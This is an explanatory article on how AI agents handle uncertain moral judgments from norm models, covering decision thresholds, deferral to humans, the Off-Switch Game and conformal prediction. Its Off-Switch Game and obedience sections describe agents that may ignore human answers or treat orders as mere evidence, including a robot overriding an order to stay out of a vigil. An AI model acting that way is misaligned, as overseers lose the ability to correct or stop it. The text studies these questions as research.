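# How agents act on uncertain moral judgments: ensembles, cautious bounds and asking a human

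## Norm models, norm scores and two kinds of doubt

A norm model is a machine-learning model that judges whether an action is socially or morally acceptable. Researchers train these models on large collections of human judgments, and some AI agents, including simulated household robots and programs that play text games, consult one before they act. The agent usually receives the judgment as a single number. These judgments are often uncertain and sometimes wrong, and much research concerns how the agent should respond. It can compare several models, lean toward the worse possibility, keep open every judgment that the model cannot rule out, or ask a person. Some of these methods start from the single number, while others try to replace it with something more informative.

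Norm models are trained on short descriptions of behaviour, each labelled with a verdict. In *Aligning AI with Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) built the commonsense-morality part of a dataset called ETHICS by asking crowdworkers to write pairs of first-person scenarios. The narrator does something clearly wrong in one scenario of each pair but not in the other. They added longer scenarios from Reddit, bringing the total to about 21,000, and trained language models to predict whether the narrator clearly should not have done what was described. RoBERTa-large, a language model of that period, matched the labels on 90% of the ordinary test items and 63% of a harder set.

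In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained Delphi, a larger model, on 1.7 million judgments compiled from the short ETHICS scenarios and several other datasets. Delphi sorts an action into one of three classes (positive, negative, or "discretionary", meaning up to the individual). It also generates a phrase evaluating the action, calling "helping a friend" good and "helping a friend spread fake news" bad. On new examples from the same collection, its answers matched the crowdworkers' labels 92.8% of the time. Those crowdworkers were mostly educated white Americans, so Delphi largely reflects that group's norms.

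The norm score is the single number that such a model gives an action, usually read as the probability that the action is unacceptable. For an ETHICS classifier it is the probability of "clearly wrong", and for Delphi the probability of the negative class. (Datasets about robots tend to use ratings of appropriateness, which run the other way.)

### From score to choice

Suppose a household robot is due to vacuum this afternoon but finds guests in the living room. It can vacuum now or wait until they leave. Vacuuming now is worth 10 points to the robot's task and waiting is worth 6, and the designer subtracts ten times the norm score from each. Waiting offends almost nobody, so its norm score is 0.02 and its total is 5.8. If vacuuming has a norm score of 0.2, its total is 8 and the robot vacuums. If the score is 0.5, the total is 5 and the robot waits. The choice flips at a score of 0.42,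 so a modest error in the score can change what the robot does.

Real lists of candidates are longer. *RobotValues* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, has 59,612 candidate actions for 8,707 images of domestic scenes, and the candidates within a scene favour different human values.

Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, built agents that work in much this way. Their norm model had been trained on *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic strip in which one character always behaves badly and the other well. At each step of a text game, the environment lists the available actions. The norm model takes a sentence describing each action and returns a raw score for "normative" and another for "non-normative". In one version of the agent, the agent multiplies its own raw preference for each action by the difference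 between the two scores, then picks from the re-ranked list.

In a tie, the difference is zero, so the product is zero, and an action the agent had strongly favoured gets the same value as one it had strongly disfavoured. In a second version, the difference multiplies the reward for the task, so a tie reduces that reward to zero. A tie therefore affects behaviour in the same way whatever produced it.

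The score can also be used earlier, when training the model that proposes an agent's actions. In *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) used it to train a small language model that proposes actions for their agent, GALAD, which they tested on the text adventures of the Jiminy Cricket benchmark. They weighted each training example by one minus Delphi's probability of "bad", so an example at 0.5 counted half as much as a plainly harmless one. An agent trained this way may never propose a doubtful action.

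### Two living rooms with the same score

Suppose vacuuming has a norm score of 0.5 in two different living rooms. In the first, guests are sitting in silence around a photograph with candles in front of it. Almost anyone would tell the robot to stay out, but the norm model's training data contain nothing like this scene, so the model has no basis for a higher or lower score. In the second, two old friends of the household are chatting on the sofa, and the robot would be working at the far end of the room. The training data contain thousands of scenes like this one, and about half of the people who rated them called the vacuuming fine, while the other half called it rude.

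The doubt in the first room is model uncertainty, which comes from the model's limited knowledge and which more data could reduce. A few hundred judgments about vigils would push the score toward 1. The second room is a matter of human disagreement, a real split in how people judge a case, and it remains however good the model is. More data would only confirm the 0.5. A situation of this sort, on which informed people give clearly divided judgments, is an ambiguous case. (Statisticians speak of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, which is roughly the same division.)

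Researchers have not always distinguished the two kinds of doubt. In *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) showed that some papers on language models treat the output probability as a sign of whether the model is right, while others treat it as a forecast of how people's answers will divide. They ask whether an evenly spread output should mean that every answer is plausible or that nobody should trust the prediction, which can't be determined from the probabilities alone.

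Pure model uncertainty is easy to find. In experiments by Al Nahian and colleagues, the comic-strip model gave "shoot robbers" average confidences of 0.32 for normative and 0.29 for non-normative, across several phrasings by crowdworkers. For "go north" the figures were 0.27 and 0.31, which made walking north less acceptable than shooting robbers by that measure. Walking north is not morally controversial, and the model was uncertain because the action fell outside its training data.

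In *Mind Your Manners!*, Tjomsland, Kalkan and Gunes (2022) measured how much people agree about robot actions, including vacuuming. They generated 1,000 simulated living-room scenes with varying numbers of people, children and pets, and had 15 people per scene rate what a robot might do there from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between scenes. For vacuuming in the area around the robot, it was 0.32 for single raters and 0.85 for averages over all 15. So a model can learn a scene's average rating quite precisely even though any two people may well rate that scene differently. Some of the difference comes from careless answers and different habits in using a five-point scale rather than from different views about manners.

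Averaging the ratings hides how much people disagree. The mean is 3 if all 15 people give a scene a 3, and also if seven give it a 1, seven a 5 and one a 3. *Mind the Context* (2026), which trains a model of appropriate robot actions on a later version of the same kind of data, still averages all ratings of an action in a scene into one target score.

Tjomsland and colleagues also tried to estimate the two kinds of doubt separately. They used a Bayesian neural network, in which each weight is a probability distribution instead of a fixed number, and planned for 100 runs per scene, drawing new weights for each run. Each run yields a predicted rating and a predicted variance around it. The variance of the predicted ratings across runs estimates model uncertainty, and the average predicted variance estimates disagreement and noise. The two add up to the total uncertainty.

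The same calculation works for a norm score. Suppose five runs return 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 at the vigil, and 0.5 every time in the room with the two friends. The mean is 0.5 in both rooms, and a yes-or-no outcome with that probability has a variance of 0.25. At the vigil, 0.10 of this comes from the spread between runs, and the remaining 0.15 looks like human disagreement. With the two friends, the whole 0.25 is disagreement. The method distinguishes the rooms, but imperfectly, because people hardly disagree about vigils and the 0.15 arises only from several runs wrongly predicting that they would. When a model has little information about a case, its estimate of human disagreement is also subject to model uncertainty.

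Disagreement among people is sometimes predictable. In *StARS*, Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues (2026) used an extended version of the living-room data, with 444 identifiable raters, to predict how each person would rate each action. Their technique came from recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products to customers. With the strongest of their scene models, taking account of who was rating reduced the typical error from 1.26 to 1.09 rating points, or by about a quarter in squared error, and raised the correlation with the actual ratings from 0.31 to 0.57. Part of the improvement may come simply from some raters being stricter than others overall, since the model includes a term for that.

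The line between model uncertainty and human disagreement depends on whose judgment the score represents. If the host is known to hate noise, the evenly split question in the second room becomes easy for the robot. The population is as divided as before, but the robot now has to predict only the host's judgment.

### Calibration

One way to try to correct the score is to check its calibration, meaning how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of 100 predictions made with a probability of 0.9, about 90 should turn out correct. For the robot, this would mean gathering all the scenes in which vacuuming had a norm score of 0.3 and checking whether it was unacceptable in about 30% of them.

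The correct score for a scene depends on what "unacceptable" means. Suppose 30% of people object to vacuuming in a certain scene. If the label records the majority view, the scene counts as acceptable, and a well-informed model should score it near 0. If the score should match the share of people who object, it should be 0.3. Baan and colleagues point out that common explanations of calibration are loose enough to allow either reading, and a model can do well by one standard and badly by the other.

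Calibration is also a property of averages. If vacuuming were unacceptable in half of all scenes, a model that returned 0.5 for every scene, from an empty room to a crowded party, would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help the robot decide when to vacuum.

Baan and colleagues prefer to use the predicted probabilities to describe how people divide, and to estimate the model's reliability separately, for instance with a second model that predicts the first one's errors. This seems right in principle, but it requires several good judgments of every situation, and they acknowledge that it is unclear how many are enough. The robot data of Ozbey and colleagues have about three ratings per scene, and three yes-or-no verdicts cannot show an even split.

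### What ETHICS left out

ETHICS is also deliberately limited to clear cases. Hendrycks and colleagues avoided asking about divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. Five other workers then relabelled each short scenario, which stayed in the dataset only if at least four of them agreed. The longer scenarios came from a Reddit forum whose users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong, and each needed at least 100 votes with 95% agreement.

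The check by five workers is weaker than it looks. If people split evenly on a scenario and the five judge independently, at least four will still agree three times in eight. The choice of topics probably did more to keep ambiguous scenarios out. Either way, a classifier trained on ETHICS learns from few ambiguous cases, and any that remain carry a one-sided label.

In the training data the right answer is nearly always close to 0 or 1, so a middling score mostly reflects the limits of the model. In one example, a narrator advises a woman to undergo sterilisation "to improve the gene pool". Changing her name from Lauren to Ruth, which makes no moral difference, lowered a small classifier's probability of "clearly wrong" from 55% to 46%.

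Nothing in the training pushes the score toward 0.5 on an ambiguous case, so it may come out high or low, as if the case were clear. The wording of the task makes this worse, because the classifier learned to judge whether an action is *clearly* wrong. An action that divides people evenly arguably isn't, so a score near 0 would be defensible, but it would mislead a robot that takes 0 to mean that nobody minds. Delphi's discretionary class does not solve this, because it marks choices that are up to the individual, and people can disagree bitterly about whether a choice is up to the individual. Data on divided cases do exist. Hendrycks and colleagues set aside about 1,000 posts with near-even votes for testing, and Scruples, a collection of real-life anecdotes, records how readers' verdicts were distributed.

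### Act, avoid or ask

An unsure agent can respond in three ways. The robot can act on the score and vacuum. It can leave the floor as it is, but this also has drawbacks, and may be less acceptable than vacuuming if there is broken glass on the carpet. Or it can ask a person to decide. Researchers call this deferral, a term that also covers handing the decision to a stronger model.

The value of asking depends on the situation. At the vigil, almost anyone could give the robot the right answer. With the two friends on the sofa, a stranger's opinion is about as reliable as a coin toss, so the robot needs to ask the host or the friends themselves. Asking is also an action that the robot performs in front of the guests. In the living-room scenes of Tjomsland and colleagues, raters found "starting a conversation" most appropriate when the robot and the nearest person were facing each other.

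## Decision theory: when an unsure agent should act, avoid or ask

Whether the robot should vacuum, leave the floor alone or ask someone depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Decision theory compares the expected loss of each response, which is the sum of the losses from its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Let p be the probability that vacuuming breaks a norm, which a norm score is meant to estimate. Suppose a violation has a loss of 100, a needless refusal (leaving the floor dirty when nobody would have minded the vacuuming) has a loss of 10, and a question has a loss of 2 for the interruption. These figures are invented, and only their ratios affect the choice.

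| Response | Loss if vacuuming breaks a norm | Loss if vacuuming is fine | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 100 | 0 | 100p |
| Refuse | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − p) |
| Ask a faultless human | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ask a human who errs 10% of the time | 12 | 3 | 3 + 9p |

If the human always answers correctly, acting beats asking when 100p is less than 2, so the robot vacuums if p is below 0.02. Refusing beats asking when 10(1 − p) is less than 2, so it refuses if p is above 0.8. Between those values, it asks. If nobody is available to answer, the robot switches from acting to refusing at p = 1/11, about 0.09. This threshold is far below one half because a violation is ten times as bad as a needless refusal.

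If the human answers wrongly 10% of the time, the robot will commit one in ten of the violations it asks about and forgo one in ten of the harmless actions. The range of p in which it should ask shrinks to about 0.033–0.37. The upper end moves much further than the lower one because mistaken approval does the most damage when a violation is likely. At an error rate of 39% the range disappears, and the robot should decide without asking, whatever the value of p. The range also disappears if asking itself adds too much loss, since even a faultless answer can reduce the expected loss by at most about 9.1, the expected loss at the point where acting and refusing are equally good.

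These figures assume that the human errs equally often in both directions. Someone who approves every request prevents no violations, so asking that person has an expected loss of 100p + 2, which is always worse than acting without asking.

The rule also leads to different choices in the two living rooms where vacuuming had a norm score of 0.5. Refusing has a loss of 5 in either room. At the vigil, if a passer-by would answer correctly 98% of the time, asking has an expected loss of 3.1, so the robot should ask. In the room with the two old friends, a stranger could only guess, so asking one has an expected loss of 29.5. The robot should refuse to vacuum there unless it can reach the host, whose answer would settle the matter with a loss of 2.

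### Chow's rule and learning to defer

Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gives a simpler version of this rule for pattern recognition systems that may reject a case instead of labelling it. If a wrong label has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c, the best policy is to reject whenever the most likely label has a probability below 1 − c. With two labels, the system rejects when the probability of either one lies between c and 1 − c.

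The system doesn't need an exact probability for this. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, if c is 0.2, a probability of 0.88 leads to the same decision as one of 0.96, because both are above 0.8. By the same reasoning, the household robot doesn't need to distinguish 0.3 from 0.6 when it can ask a faultless human. It does need to distinguish 0.01 from 0.03, but it is hard to check whether it can. If the true probability of a violation is 0.02 in each of 100 independent test scenes, there is about a 13% chance that none of them will contain a violation.

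Chow's band is symmetrical because both kinds of mistake cost the same. When the costs differ, the two thresholds lie at different distances from the middle, as with 0.02 and 0.8. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes another option, choosing the two thresholds that minimise the total cost. A designer could do this for a norm model using labelled scenes, which would partly make up for scores that are consistently too high or too low.

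Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every rejected case. But when rejected cases go to a person, the penalty depends on how well that person handles each one. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) studied this problem, known as learning to defer, in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. If every wrong answer carries the same penalty and asking carries none, the best policy is to hand over a case when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. Any penalty for asking is added to the expected penalty for the expert's errors.

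The best cases to hand over are therefore those where the human does better than the model, which may not be the most doubtful ones. Suppose a norm model is 60% likely to be right about one scene and 90% about another, while the available human is 55% likely to be right about the first and 99% about the second. An agent that defers on its most doubtful case hands over the first scene and lowers the chance of a right answer by 5 percentage points. It should hand over the second instead, which raises the chance by 9 points. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that, for agents built on language models, whether stepping in would change the outcome matters more than the probability that a run will fail.

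Mozannar and Sontag show that training the norm model first and comparing its confidence with the human's afterwards can fail when the model is too simple to handle every case. In their example, the data contain two groups, and the expert labels the larger one perfectly. A model that can only draw a straight boundary is likely to separate neither group properly if it is trained to fit both. It would do better to leave the larger group to the expert and learn only the other one. Their method therefore trains the model and the decision to defer together. It adds "defer" to the model's possible outputs and learns from examples that record both the expert's answer and the correct one.

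For norms, the difficulty is defining the correct answer. If the label on an evenly split scene comes from one randomly chosen rater, another random rater will match it about half the time. The trained system would then gain little by handing such scenes over to a person, however doubtful its own prediction. Failing to hand them over would be a mistake if the host is at home, but the system can learn this only from records of the host's own answers.

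### When the spread among models matters

When an agent consults several norm models and judges a single choice by expected loss, only the average of their scores matters, however widely the scores vary. Suppose the five scores at the vigil, which ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, come from five models that are equally likely to be right. The expected loss of vacuuming is the average of 10, 20, 50, 80 and 90, which is 50. If all five models return 0.5, the expected loss is also 50. The two match because the loss is proportional to p, so averaging the losses gives the same result as calculating the loss from the average p.

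An agent that maximises reward, but is unsure of its rewards and cannot learn more about them, behaves exactly as if each uncertain reward were equal to its mean. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) recall this long-known result in *The Off-Switch Game*.

A wide spread may still be a sign that the average is wrong. If 15% of past scenes with an average of 0.05 and a wide spread turned out to be violations, the agent should use 0.15 for the next such scene. The agent then uses the spread to correct p and applies the same rule as before.

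The spread of the models' estimates matters, apart from their average, when a question can show which model to trust. Suppose four models return 0.01 and a fifth returns 0.21, for an average of 0.05. Acting now has an expected loss of 5. A question about the household's customs would reveal which model is right without settling the case itself. The robot would then act four times in five, with an expected loss of 1, and otherwise refuse, with an expected loss of 7.9. The average is 2.38, so the answer reduces the expected loss by 2.62, which is more than the loss of 2 from asking. The answer may also be useful in later scenes. If all five models return 0.05, the same question does not reduce the expected loss.

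A wide spread is not enough, however. The five scores at the vigil vary much more, but all of them are above 0.09, so the robot would refuse whichever model turned out to be right. Learning which one it was would change nothing. (Asking directly whether to vacuum would still pay, because that answer settles the case.)

The spread also matters to a risk-averse agent, but only over many scenes. In a single scene, the chance of a violation is p whatever the spread, and an agent that especially dislikes violations can weight them more heavily. Suppose the robot vacuums in 100 scenes. If each has an independent 5% chance of a violation, the robot will commit about five. If instead one of the split models is right about all the scenes, the robot will probably commit about one violation, but there is a one-in-five chance that it will commit about 21. The average is five in both cases, but a cautious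 designer would worry much more about the second.

An agent may also be averse to ambiguity, meaning that it dislikes not knowing the probabilities. One version judges each response by the model that gives it the greatest loss. With the split models, that loss is 21 for acting and 9.9 for refusing, so the agent refuses, even though the expected-loss rule prefers acting to refusing. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that agents averse to risk or ambiguity sometimes turn down free information. An agent that gives special weight to the worst outcome also gives special weight to the chance that an answer will mislead it, so it may ask less than one that minimises expected loss.

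Spread matters most when the agent searches many actions. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the best estimate is, on average, worse than its estimate, even if no single estimate is biased, because the search favours options that happen to be overestimated. In the paper's example, quoted in the online entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85. With 30 options it would average about 2.

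A robot that picks the action with the lowest norm score has the same problem, and the scenes in *RobotValues* have about seven candidate actions each. Smith and Winkler's remedy is a Bayesian adjustment that moves each estimate toward the average, and moves noisier estimates further. Suppose candidate actions have an average norm score of 0.20. One action has a score of 0.02 from models that disagree widely, and another has 0.04 from models that nearly agree. If the noise in the first estimate is as large as the real variation among actions, the adjustment moves it halfway to the average, to 0.11. If the noise in the second is a ninth as large, that score moves only to 0.056, which makes the second action the better choice.

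Good average accuracy does not prevent this. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is accurate, stable and calibrated on randomly assigned treatments, yet the treatment with the highest predicted benefit delivers none of it. This happens because the search selects a treatment where data are sparse and the model's errors are large. An agent searching for acceptable actions could likewise choose one unlike anything its norm model was trained on. Pessimistic scores, which raise the norm score where it is more uncertain, are a rougher protection against the same effect.

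### The Off-Switch Game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also use the value of a question in their well-known argument that uncertainty about human values gives an agent a reason to defer. They model a game between a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human, U, may be positive or negative. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch the robot off. The robot aims only to bring about what the human values, but only the human knows U.

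A rational human permits the action exactly when U is at least zero. Waiting then gives the robot the benefits of acting without the harms, so the robot never does worse by waiting than by deciding alone. The gain from waiting is the smaller of the expected harm from acting regardless and the expected benefit lost by switching off. It is positive whenever the robot thinks that both good and bad outcomes are possible. This matches the household robot example when asking has no downside and the human never errs, where the range for asking runs from 0 to 1.

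Neth uses an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. A digital assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. It thinks the value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking is worth 10 on average. Asking is worth 18, because Alice accepts 60% of the time and the booking is then worth 30 on average. If Rob is more confident that the booking is good for her and puts the value between −10 and 90, booking is worth 40 and asking 40.5. The advantage of asking has fallen from 8 to 0.5, so if asking loses more than 0.5 in value, Rob does better to book without asking.

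Human error further weakens the reason to ask. In Neth's version of the confident case, Alice gives the opposite of her real preference with probability ε. Asking is then worth 40.5 − 41ε, and booking without asking is worth 40, so Rob does better not to ask once ε passes about 1.2%. More confident agents stop asking at even lower error rates.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a general formula for this trade-off. The robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Write π(U) for the probability that the human permits an action of value U, and C for the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The gain from waiting is

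Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty, σ², and with how strongly the human's decisions respond to the real value of the action. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the off switch were pressed at random, and it can outweigh the first when σ² is small or the human's decisions are erratic. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car is fairly sure of what it should do and the toddler's judgment is poor.

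Neth separates deferring from learning. An agent that maximises expected utility and trusts itself to update its beliefs correctly never expects to lose by listening to the answer, if it can then choose freely. But it is also free to ignore the answer. With an error rate of 2%, Rob would listen to Alice and book the hotel whatever she said. This result is of little help to a designer who wants people to be able to stop an agent, because it gives the agent only a reason to gather information, which is weaker than a reason to obey.

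An agent arguably should not obey orders it has good grounds to think mistaken. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) proved that the best robot in their model follows every order only if the human is perfectly rational. Otherwise it does better by treating orders as evidence about what the human wants. They also found that this advantage depends on a good model of the human. A robot whose model leaves out something people care about obeys less than it should. If a household robot's model covered noise and cleanliness but not mourning, it might treat an order to stay out of the vigil as a mistake.

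The human may also know less than the agent about the facts. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) give an example in which an assistant can run a program to delete files. The human knows which of two operating systems is installed, but only the assistant knows which one the program suits. A mismatched program crashes the older system, for a payoff of −5, but fails almost harmlessly on the newer one, for a payoff of −1. If the assistant always waits for approval, the pair's average payoff is at most 1. If it runs programs suited to the older system without asking and waits only with those suited to the newer one, the average is 1.75. Garber and colleagues prove that when one side knows everything the other knows, that side can safely make the decision alone.

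A question can fail for the same reason. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot whose sensors detect a broken shelf bracket that the human operator cannot see. Retrieving an item at speed would be worth 430 on a sound shelf and −840 on this one. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so she expects retrieval to be worth 49 on average and would approve it. Asking would subtract 100 from the payoff without changing her decision, so the robot goes ahead and the stack falls. If the operator took the question as a warning, she would stop the robot. Asking would then be worthwhile if the robot put the chance that she is someone who would lose 840 in the accident above 12% (the 100 lost by asking divided by the 840 saved). A question about a norm should probably also include the reason for the doubt.

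### The Mechanical Conscience penalty

Some designs penalize doubt instead of comparing the losses of acting, refusing and asking. *Mechanical Conscience* (Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues, 2026) proposes a filter between an agent's ordinary controller and its motors that adjusts each proposed action as little as it can while lowering a penalty. The main part of the penalty, Ψ, is a weighted sum of how badly the action violates each norm. The second part covers doubt. A classifier gives probabilities to classes such as "admissible" and "inadmissible", and Ω = 1 − max p, where max p is the probability of the most likely class. The full penalty is Ψ + ρΩ, and the designer sets ρ according to how cautious the agent should be.

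Batzorig and colleagues state that Ω lies between 0 and 1. With two classes, Ω cannot exceed 0.5, because the likelier class has a probability of at least 0.5. A designer who chose ρ assuming that complete doubt means Ω = 1 would get only half the intended caution.

More oddly, the formula's penalty falls as a violation becomes more likely, once the probability passes one half. If p is again the probability of a violation, Ω equals p up to one half and 1 − p after that. Up to one half, the penalty ρΩ is the expected loss from a violation when a violation has a loss of ρ, so it matches the expected-loss rule's measure of the risk of acting. Above one half, it doesn't. An action that is 95% likely to be inadmissible has an Ω of 0.05, while one that is 30% likely to be has an Ω of 0.3. The filter then depends on Ψ to stop the first action. But Ψ comes from norms that somebody specified in advance,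 which Batzorig and colleagues list as a limitation, and a learned classifier would be most useful for the norms that nobody thought to specify.

Ω also doesn't separate ignorance from disagreement. It is 0.5 both at the vigil and in the room with the two friends, so the filter applies the same pressure in both cases. Batzorig and colleagues prove that the full penalty reaches zero only if the action is admissible and the classifier is certain. They take this to mean that an agent is penalized for its doubt until confidence returns. In an ambiguous case confidence never returns, so the agent would be penalized permanently because people disagree. The formula also has no option to ask a human.

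These problems may be fixable. Batzorig and colleagues suggest that ensembles or conformal prediction could replace Ω, and a measure based on disagreement among models would at least distinguish the two rooms. In their simulations of four agents crossing a shared space, the filter cut the share of time steps with near-collisions from 18.7% to 2.4%, while task completion fell from 96.4% to 91.5%. These results leave the question open, because the norms were exact distances between agents and the filters compared used Ψ without the term for doubt.

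### Where the probabilities come from

The thresholds of 0.02 and 0.8 follow from the losses by arithmetic, so an experiment can only test whether the losses are right and whether a score of 0.01 means a 1% probability. If the true probability is 0.05 when the score is 0.01, the robot vacuums at an expected loss of 5 instead of asking at a loss of 2, and nothing in the rule reveals the mistake.

Neth raises the same problem for the Off-Switch Game. Part of the game's appeal was that designers would not have to specify human preferences correctly, since the agent would always check. But if answers can mislead, the agent's decision to check depends on its prior beliefs about those preferences, which are presumably just as hard to get right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had partly anticipated this. In their calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence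 justified, and they warned that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one ineffective.

Long tasks make the probabilities even harder to check. An agent that takes 50 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of a violation, has a 39% chance of committing at least one. If the losses add up across steps, the rule for single steps remains correct on average. But the chance of finishing the whole task without a violation depends on how the errors are connected. Lin and colleagues show that good calibration at each step does not guarantee good calibration for the run. They also tested the confidence reported by agents built on four language models during tasks of up to 50 steps. It did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number, and combining all the steps hid overconfidence late in the runs.

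## Conformal prediction: guarantees on the error rate and their conditions

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began developing in the late 1990s, limits how often a model is wrong without assuming that its probabilities are accurate. It produces a prediction set, which contains every label that can't be ruled out at a chosen error rate, instead of a single answer. If the norm model is poor, the sets grow and the robot asks more questions, but the error rate stays at or below the chosen level. This guarantee holds only on average, and only if new cases resemble the judged cases used to set the threshold for including a label.

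### Split conformal prediction step by step

The usual version, split conformal prediction, needs some judged cases that were not used to train the norm model. Suppose the household robot's designer has 19 such scenes, each labelled "acceptable" or "unacceptable", and tolerates an error rate, α, of 10%.

1. The designer runs the norm model on each scene and calculates 1 − p(true label), where p(true label) is the probability that the model gave to the label people chose. If people called the vacuuming unacceptable and the model gave that label a probability of 0.2, the result is 0.8. High values mark the scenes where the model did badly.
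2. The designer sorts the values and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of scenes. Here the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18. Suppose the 18th smallest value is 0.7. This is the threshold.
3. For a new action, the robot keeps every label for which 1 − p(label) is at most 0.7. In other words, it keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.3.
4. If one label remains, the robot acts or refuses accordingly. If both remain, it asks.

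An action with a norm score of 0.4 has a probability of 0.4 for "unacceptable" and 0.6 for "acceptable". Both are above 0.3, so the robot asks. At a norm score of 0.1, only "acceptable" is above 0.3 and the robot goes ahead, while at 0.8 only "unacceptable" is and it refuses.

If the new scene comes from the same source as the other 19, its value is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the joint ranking. It therefore has an 18/20, or 90%, chance of being among the lowest 18, in which case the set contains the true label. This holds even if the model's probabilities are wrong. The formal condition is exchangeability, which means that the order of the 20 scenes carries no information.

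The n + 1 in the formula counts the new scene along with the old ones. With eight scenes, the designer would need the ninth smallest of eight values, which doesn't exist, so the robot would have to keep both labels and always ask. An error rate of 1% requires at least 99 scenes.

With two labels and a threshold of 0.7, the robot asks whenever the norm score is between 0.3 and 0.7. Chow's rule gives the same band for a rejection loss of 0.3, but here the judged scenes determine the band without regard to the losses, which can lead to bad decisions. With the losses used earlier, acting on a true probability of 0.1 has an expected loss of 10, while asking a faultless human has a loss of 2. The robot acts anyway, so a designer who cares about those losses should pick an error rate much lower than 10%.

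A very accurate norm model can push the threshold below 0.5. If the threshold were 0.4, a norm score of 0.5 would leave neither label in the set. When the set is empty, it is also sensible for the agent to ask a human.

### What the average hides

A set with both labels always contains the true one, so only sets with one label or none can miss it. Suppose that up to 10% of all the robot's sets may miss the true label, and that half of the sets hold one label and the rest hold both. All the misses then fall in the one-label half, so up to 20% of the decisions that the robot makes alone can be wrong. If it asks a human in four cases out of five, up to half of the decisions it makes alone can be wrong.

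The guarantee also averages over kinds of scene. Coverage is the share of cases whose set contains the true label. If 5% of scenes are vigils and other rare occasions, the robot could misjudge every one and still reach 90% coverage overall, as long as it covered 94.7% of the rest. If only 8% of actions are unacceptable, a robot that calls every action acceptable has 92% coverage. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that applied papers sometimes wrongly describe the method as giving "personalized" measures of uncertainty.

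One remedy is to calculate a separate threshold for each group of cases. A threshold based only on the unacceptable scenes would limit how often the robot mistakes an unacceptable action for an acceptable one. But each group needs its own judged scenes, and someone has to think of the group in advance, which is hard for vigils.

The 90% is also an average over possible calibration samples. A designer who happens to collect easy scenes gets a threshold that excludes too many labels. With 19 independent scenes, there is about an 8% chance that the robot's real coverage is below 80%.

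### When the agent selects its own cases

Exchangeability fails when the agent's choices determine which cases it meets, as in the optimizer's curse. If 2% of candidate actions are unacceptable but have a norm score near zero, a test on randomly chosen actions will find few mistakes. But a robot that searches seven candidates per scene will come across at least one such action in about 13% of scenes, if the errors are independent.

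Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conformal Policy Control* that prediction sets valid for any fixed policy, or way of choosing actions, can still lose their guarantee once the agent uses them to choose its policy. They start from a safe policy, one whose risk the designer already accepts. The agent knows how much more often a new policy would take each action, even though it doesn't know how the world will respond. If the safe policy vacuumed near guests 10% of the time and the new one would do so 60% of the time, each past complaint about vacuuming near guests gets six times the weight in the estimate for the new policy.

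The method caps this ratio. It starts close to the old policy and loosens the cap until the estimated risk, including an allowance for the worst possible next case, reaches the tolerated level. In a test that used artificial sequences to imitate the design of biological molecules, over 80% of an uncontrolled agent's proposals soon broke the constraints. The cap let the researchers control that rate directly. Moderate control also slightly improved the best designs, probably because the agent wasted fewer attempts.

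For norms, the main difficulty is probably that the safe policy must have taken every action at least occasionally. If a robot has never vacuumed near guests, for example, there are no complaints about that to reweight. The mix of situations also has to stay the same. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee still holds only on average, so it is more useful for deciding whether to deploy an agent than whether a single action is safe.

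### Limiting harm instead of misses

Split conformal prediction counts every miss equally, so interrupting a conversation counts as much as disrupting a vigil. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) generalises the method to limit the expected loss. The loss must have an upper limit and never increase as the system becomes more cautious.

Let λ be the robot's level of caution, R(λ) the average harm that it would have done in the n judged scenes at that level, and B the greatest possible harm in one scene. The method chooses the smallest λ for which

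n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is now the limit on expected harm. The second term assumes that the new scene will bring the greatest possible harm. If every miss has a harm of 1, the formula reduces to split conformal prediction.

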